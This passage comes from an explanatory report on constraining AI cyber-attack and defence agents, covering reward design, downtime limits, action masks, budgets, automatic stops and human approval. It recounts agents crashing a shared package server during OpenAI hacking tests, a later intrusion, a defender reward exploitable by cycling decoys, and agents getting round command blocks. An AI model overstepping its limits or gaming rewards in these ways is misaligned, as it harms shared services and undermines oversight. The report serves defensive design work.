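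| Reward values for the attacker | Experts' defender | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The first version was never the best, and it improved after people corrected it. The differences are also uncertain because each number depends on the two or three fastest attacks out of 50.

Price and colleagues recommend checking a scoring rule by calculating how simple imaginary players would score, such as one that does nothing or one that only attacks. The same check would reveal a flaw in the first version of the defender's reward. Placing a decoy earns 20 points, removing it loses 10, and the recurring amounts cancel out. A defender could therefore earn points indefinitely by placing and removing decoys, without protecting anything.

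### Attackers with their own rewards

These designs apply only to agents that the designer trains. They may prevent some accidents in a developer's own tests, such as the one at OpenAI, which trained the agents and owned the server. But a criminal group or a hostile government chooses its own agent's reward, and a saboteur would probably reward outages.

Penalising an attacker for downtime during training could leave the defender less prepared, because it would never practise against an opponent that tries to take the network down. Developers may therefore need to train two kinds of attacker. One would be penalised for downtime and could be used in tests on real systems, while the other would be free to cause outages but would run only in a simulator.

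A defender's designer can still influence a real attacker by making an outage less useful. Suppose the company in the theft example has backup monitoring that the attacker cannot reach. Knocking out the main system would then leave the chance of theft at 0.3 and waste an action. An attacker that gains only from the theft would have no reason to cause the outage, but one that earns points for the outage itself still would.

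## Hard limits on what the agents may do

An agent can still gain from causing an outage if the outage earns it more than the downtime penalty deducts. In the theft example, where stealing the data earned 10 points, a penalty of 0.345 points per step was enough to offset the largest possible gain from a 20-step outage. If stealing the data earned 100 points, knocking out the monitoring would be worth 29.9 points to the attacker, and the same penalty would deduct only 6.9 over 20 steps.

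A constraint is a limit on what an agent may do, regardless of how much reward it could gain by breaking that limit. Designers can write a limit into the learning problem or enforce it in the software around the agent. If the limit is in the learning problem, the agent usually learns to respect it only on average, so it may still break it at times.

### A limit on average downtime

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out the standard approach. Each step has a cost as well as a reward. Here the cost is 1 if the service is down and 0 if it is up, so without discounting, an episode's total cost is its number of steps of downtime. The designer wants the policy $\pi$ that solves

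$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected downtime and $d$ is the limit. A learning agent needs a single number to maximise, so many methods combine the two in a formula known as the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is a price per step of downtime and cannot be negative. Training alternates between two steps:

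1. The agent learns as usual, but loses $\lambda$ points for each step of downtime.
2. The algorithm measures the average downtime and updates the price, with step size $\alpha$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\bigr)$$

The penalty for downtime rises while downtime is above the limit and falls while it is below. The designer decides how much downtime to allow and no longer has to guess how large the penalty should be.

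Suppose the attacker in the theft example may cause an average of 2 steps of downtime per episode, and $\alpha = 0.01$. The price starts at zero, so the agent knocks out the monitoring for 20 steps in every episode. The first update gives

$$\lambda = 0 + 0.01 \times (20 - 2) = 0.18$$

This is above the break-even penalty of 0.145, so the agent stops causing outages. The penalty then falls by 0.02 per update and reaches 0.14 after two updates. Outages are now worth causing again, so the agent resumes them and the penalty jumps to 0.32, from which it takes nine updates to fall back to 0.14. If the agent relearns its best policy after each update, it causes outages in only one round in ten, but in every episode of that round, and average downtime is exactly 2 steps.

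Real agents change more gradually, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of instability as a widely recognised problem. One remedy is to update the Lagrange multiplier with a controller that also reacts to how fast the constrained quantity is changing.

Even a perfectly stable learner would cause outages, because the best policy within this limit knocks out the monitoring in a randomly chosen tenth of episodes, for a return of 1.29 instead of 1.0. Hammar and Stadler proved a related result for their replicated web service, where a random mixture of two threshold rules can be the best way to keep average availability above a minimum with as few copies as possible.

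They also tested their system against ten types of intrusion on an emulated network. Average availability was 99% or higher, compared with 8% to 17% when nothing recovered the copies. However, they counted the service as available whenever enough copies were healthy and did not measure how users' requests fared. Their attackers also did not adapt.

### A limit on the worst cases

Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps and the limit is an average of 5 steps of downtime per episode. A service that is down for 5 steps in every episode meets the limit, and so does one that works perfectly for 99 episodes and is down for all of the hundredth.

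Conditional value at risk (CVaR) separates the two by averaging over only the worst cases:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q_u \, du$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of episodes that count as the worst, and $q_u$ is the downtime that a share $u$ of episodes does not exceed. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the measure is the average downtime in the worst 5 episodes out of 100. This is 5 steps for the first service and 100 for the other, so a limit of 20 would rule out the rare total outage. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to use such a limit instead of one on the average over all episodes.

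An even rarer outage could still get through, because one total outage in a thousand episodes gives a CVaR of only 10 steps. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1% would catch it, but the estimate would then use only one episode in a thousand, so the designer may need tens of thousands of episodes to make it reliable.

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) tested downtime limits in CAGE Challenge 4, where five defence agents protect a network together for 500 steps. The agents could restore machines up to 50 times per episode between them. The table covers 600 episodes for each design.

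| Defence agents | Average restores per episode | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 355.4 | 100% |
| Limit, simpler design | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Limit, full design | 48.2 | 13.8% |

The full design met the limit on average but broke it in about 83 episodes. Its CVaR term applies to the worst security scores instead of the worst downtime. With eight episodes in each training batch, the term selects only one, and the formula as printed gives that episode slightly less weight instead of more. The experiment therefore does not test a worst-case limit on downtime.

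The number of restores is also a rough measure of downtime. Each restore takes five steps, so a team could use all 50 restores on one critical server, keep it offline for half the episode and still meet the limit. A team that did nothing would also meet it, so these figures have to be read alongside how well the agents stopped attacks.

The strictest limit would apply at every step. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) notes that safe-learning methods usually limit only the expected total. Kushwaha and colleagues add that designers often enforce step-by-step limits with separate software.

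### Action masks

A mask prevents an agent from choosing forbidden actions, whatever reward they would bring. Before the agent chooses, the software adds a huge negative number to the neural network's score for each forbidden action, which reduces that action's probability to practically zero.

Hicks and colleagues recommend masking invalid actions because trying them wastes training time. Designers can also mask valid actions that would do too much harm.

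*Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (Wilson, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) tested masks on a defence agent for a simulated ship's control systems. The agent can contain, clean or recover a component, or wait. The masks stop it from containing or cleaning a component that has no alert, and from recovering a critical component that is still online. In the hardest setting, which had false alerts, missed alerts and defensive actions that sometimes failed, the masks raised the average reward from −2.79 to −0.74. A simple hand-written defender scored −1.90. The masked agent also learned faster, reaching its level of performance in under a million steps.

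Wilson and colleagues chose these masks for realism and faster learning, and left safety-critical masks to future work. They point out that the same masks must stay in place when the agent is deployed, and that masks build in their designers' assumptions. For example, this defender can't contain an infected component that has raised no alert. An attacker could also fake an alert to make containment available again.

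In *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021) put a logic solver in the agent's decision loop. The solver checks the agent's choices against written safety and security requirements, and its results also guide learning. The protection is only as good as those requirements, and each check takes time.

Limiting a defender's actions does not have to make it perform worse. In the original CAGE Challenge 4, the best hand-written defender averaged −113, while the best team of learning agents averaged −193. Silva attributes the gap partly to the hand-written rules using restores more selectively.

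Masks are harder to apply to a language-model agent that can type any command. A designer can block a particular command, but the agent may get the same effect with a script. Instructions not to cause outages are useful but are not hard limits, because the agent can still ignore them.

### Budgets for activity

A budget limits how much an agent may do. The shared server failed when each side sent 300 requests per second, but a budget of 250 per side would keep its average delay at 10 milliseconds. A budget works however strongly the two sides react, whereas a penalty on activity stabilises a race only if it is large enough.

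A budget for each agent is not enough if people can add more agents. Ten attack agents limited to 250 requests per second each could together send 2,500. The agents also need a joint budget, and the server or a gateway in front of it must enforce it, since an agent may not have information about how much traffic the others are sending. Attackers and defenders should have separate shares, or the attackers could use up the whole budget and leave the defenders unable to act.

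Agents that share a limit can exceed it by acting at the same time. Silva's software blocks further restores once the team has used all 50, but if only one is left, all five agents can still restore at once. This may explain many of the episodes over the limit in the full design, and would mean that the team exceeded it by at most four restores in those episodes. Giving each agent ten restores of its own would prevent the problem, but an agent under heavy attack could then run out while the others had plenty left.

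This block probably did more than the Lagrange multiplier to keep the full design within its limit. Silva used a step size of 0.01, so an average of 355 restores would raise the multiplier by about 3 in one update. With the block in place, the average stays close to 50, where the multiplier hardly changes. At an average of 48.2, the multiplier would gradually fall to zero.

A limit on the number of requests can also miss the ones that take the most processing time. WENDIGO needed two queries in an hour to ruin a service, so a budget in seconds of processing time would give better protection. The co-training experiments described earlier did not give attackers and defenders a joint traffic budget, so they don't show how well one would contain escalation. In a test, a tight budget also makes the attacker less realistic, because a real attacker could send more traffic.

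### Automatic stops

An automatic stop shuts agents down when a service gets into trouble, but it may have very little time to act before the service fails. In the runaway version of Richardson's race, each side goes from 250 requests per second to 300 in about 13 seconds. A stop that checks the server once a minute could easily miss this. If both sides reacted ten times faster, the same rise would take just over a second.

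Stopping episodes early can also interfere with training. It left Kunz and colleagues' attacker with too little practice to learn. Letting episodes continue after an outage is safe only in a simulator.

After its incident in July 2026, OpenAI introduced a slower stop that relies on people. Its monitoring system is meant to send a notification within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. OpenAI expects the staff on call to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under this rule, staff could have let the tests continue after the alert on 27 June only if they had conclusive evidence that it was a false alarm.

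An hour would have been quick enough to prevent the outage at OpenAI, which came a week after that alert, but it is far too slow for an escalation that takes seconds. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds. It has not published results, and false alarms would end some legitimate tests.

### Human approval

A designer can let a defence agent place decoys and analyse machines on its own, but require a person's approval before it isolates a critical host. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) recommend matching an agent's authority to the risk of its decisions, and say that operators must be able to redirect it or shut it down. Oesch and colleagues call it an open question which automated actions security teams' policies would allow.

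If approval takes three steps in the restore example, the intruder leaves before the restore, which then prevents none of the damage. At five minutes each, reviewing that server's 30 alerts a day would take two and a half hours. If an attacker added 114 fake alerts, reviewing them all would take 12 hours, and the reviewer might start approving requests without reading them properly.

Silva tested a version that asks a person for approval, but only for 30 episodes, to confirm that it worked within the limits. Thirty episodes are too few to show how often approval prevents a needless outage or how many attacks get through while the agent waits.

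### Separate test targets

If each test at OpenAI had used its own copy of the package server, an agent that crashed its copy would have interrupted only its own test. The platform that runs the tests also has to be isolated from the agents, since the blocked attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* targeted theirs.

Full isolation makes a test less realistic. OpenAI provided the server because some tests needed software packages. An agent without its usual tools may fail a task it could otherwise solve, and the test would then underestimate what the model can do. Separate copies avoid much of this problem but take more storage and work to set up. The outage is a good argument for separation, although a single incident can't show how much damage separation would prevent in general.

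OpenAI's first response was narrower. On 5 and 6 July, its staff revoked the agents' credentials, removed the login that research jobs had shared, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and restricted the types of request agents could make. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. These measures did not prevent a later intrusion.

The measures closed routes that staff already knew about and restricted what agents could ask the server to do, but agents in different tests still shared a server. The volume of activity had caused the outage, and OpenAI does not list a cap on it among the measures.

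OpenAI concludes that no single control is fully reliable, so each security goal needs several independent controls. If two independent controls each fail 10% of the time, both fail at once 1% of the time. But if both depend on the same server, one flaw in that server could defeat both, and the joint failure rate could be as high as 10%.

After discovering the intrusion on 20 July, OpenAI initially cut off all outbound network access from the test environment, and later removed the package server from it. It also blocked ExploitGym from running. These measures were much safer, but OpenAI could no longer use ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking skills.

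### Limits on only one side

A real attacker does not have to accept any of these limits and can exploit the defender's. If a defence team has 50 restores per episode, as in Silva's experiment, and an attacker provokes one every four steps, the team runs out after 200 steps and cannot restore any machines for the remaining 300.

Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that a flood of false alerts could trigger too many recoveries in their system. Their cap on simultaneous recoveries would keep most copies running, but an attacker could use false alerts to take up all the allowed recoveries while it breaks into another copy.

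Silva tested the defenders against an attacker that learned to exploit them. In the worst case, the teams with limits lost less performance than the team without. This is encouraging, but the attacker had only 20 training updates, which may be too few to discover a trick such as using up the budget first.

Designers can make these tricks harder. If the team gets one new restore every ten steps instead of 50 at the start, an attacker can still use up the available restores, but the team never waits more than ten steps for another. However, the team then responds more slowly to a sudden large attack. Designers could also let a person raise the limit in an emergency.

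Limiting only the defender can still help, because a defender can always avoid causing an outage itself, even when it can't stop an attacker from causing one. Without a limit, fake alerts could provoke the defender into keeping the factory's operational server offline all day. With a limit of 18 ten-minute restores a day, it could cause at most three hours of downtime. Even if the attacker took the server down for the other 21 hours, users would be no worse off than with the unlimited defender.

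This reply is weaker when the attacker wants to steal data. A company can bring a server back online after an outage, but it can't undo the theft of its customers' records. If a server holds such records, a day offline may do less damage than a theft, and a strict limit on restoring or isolating it could do more harm than good.
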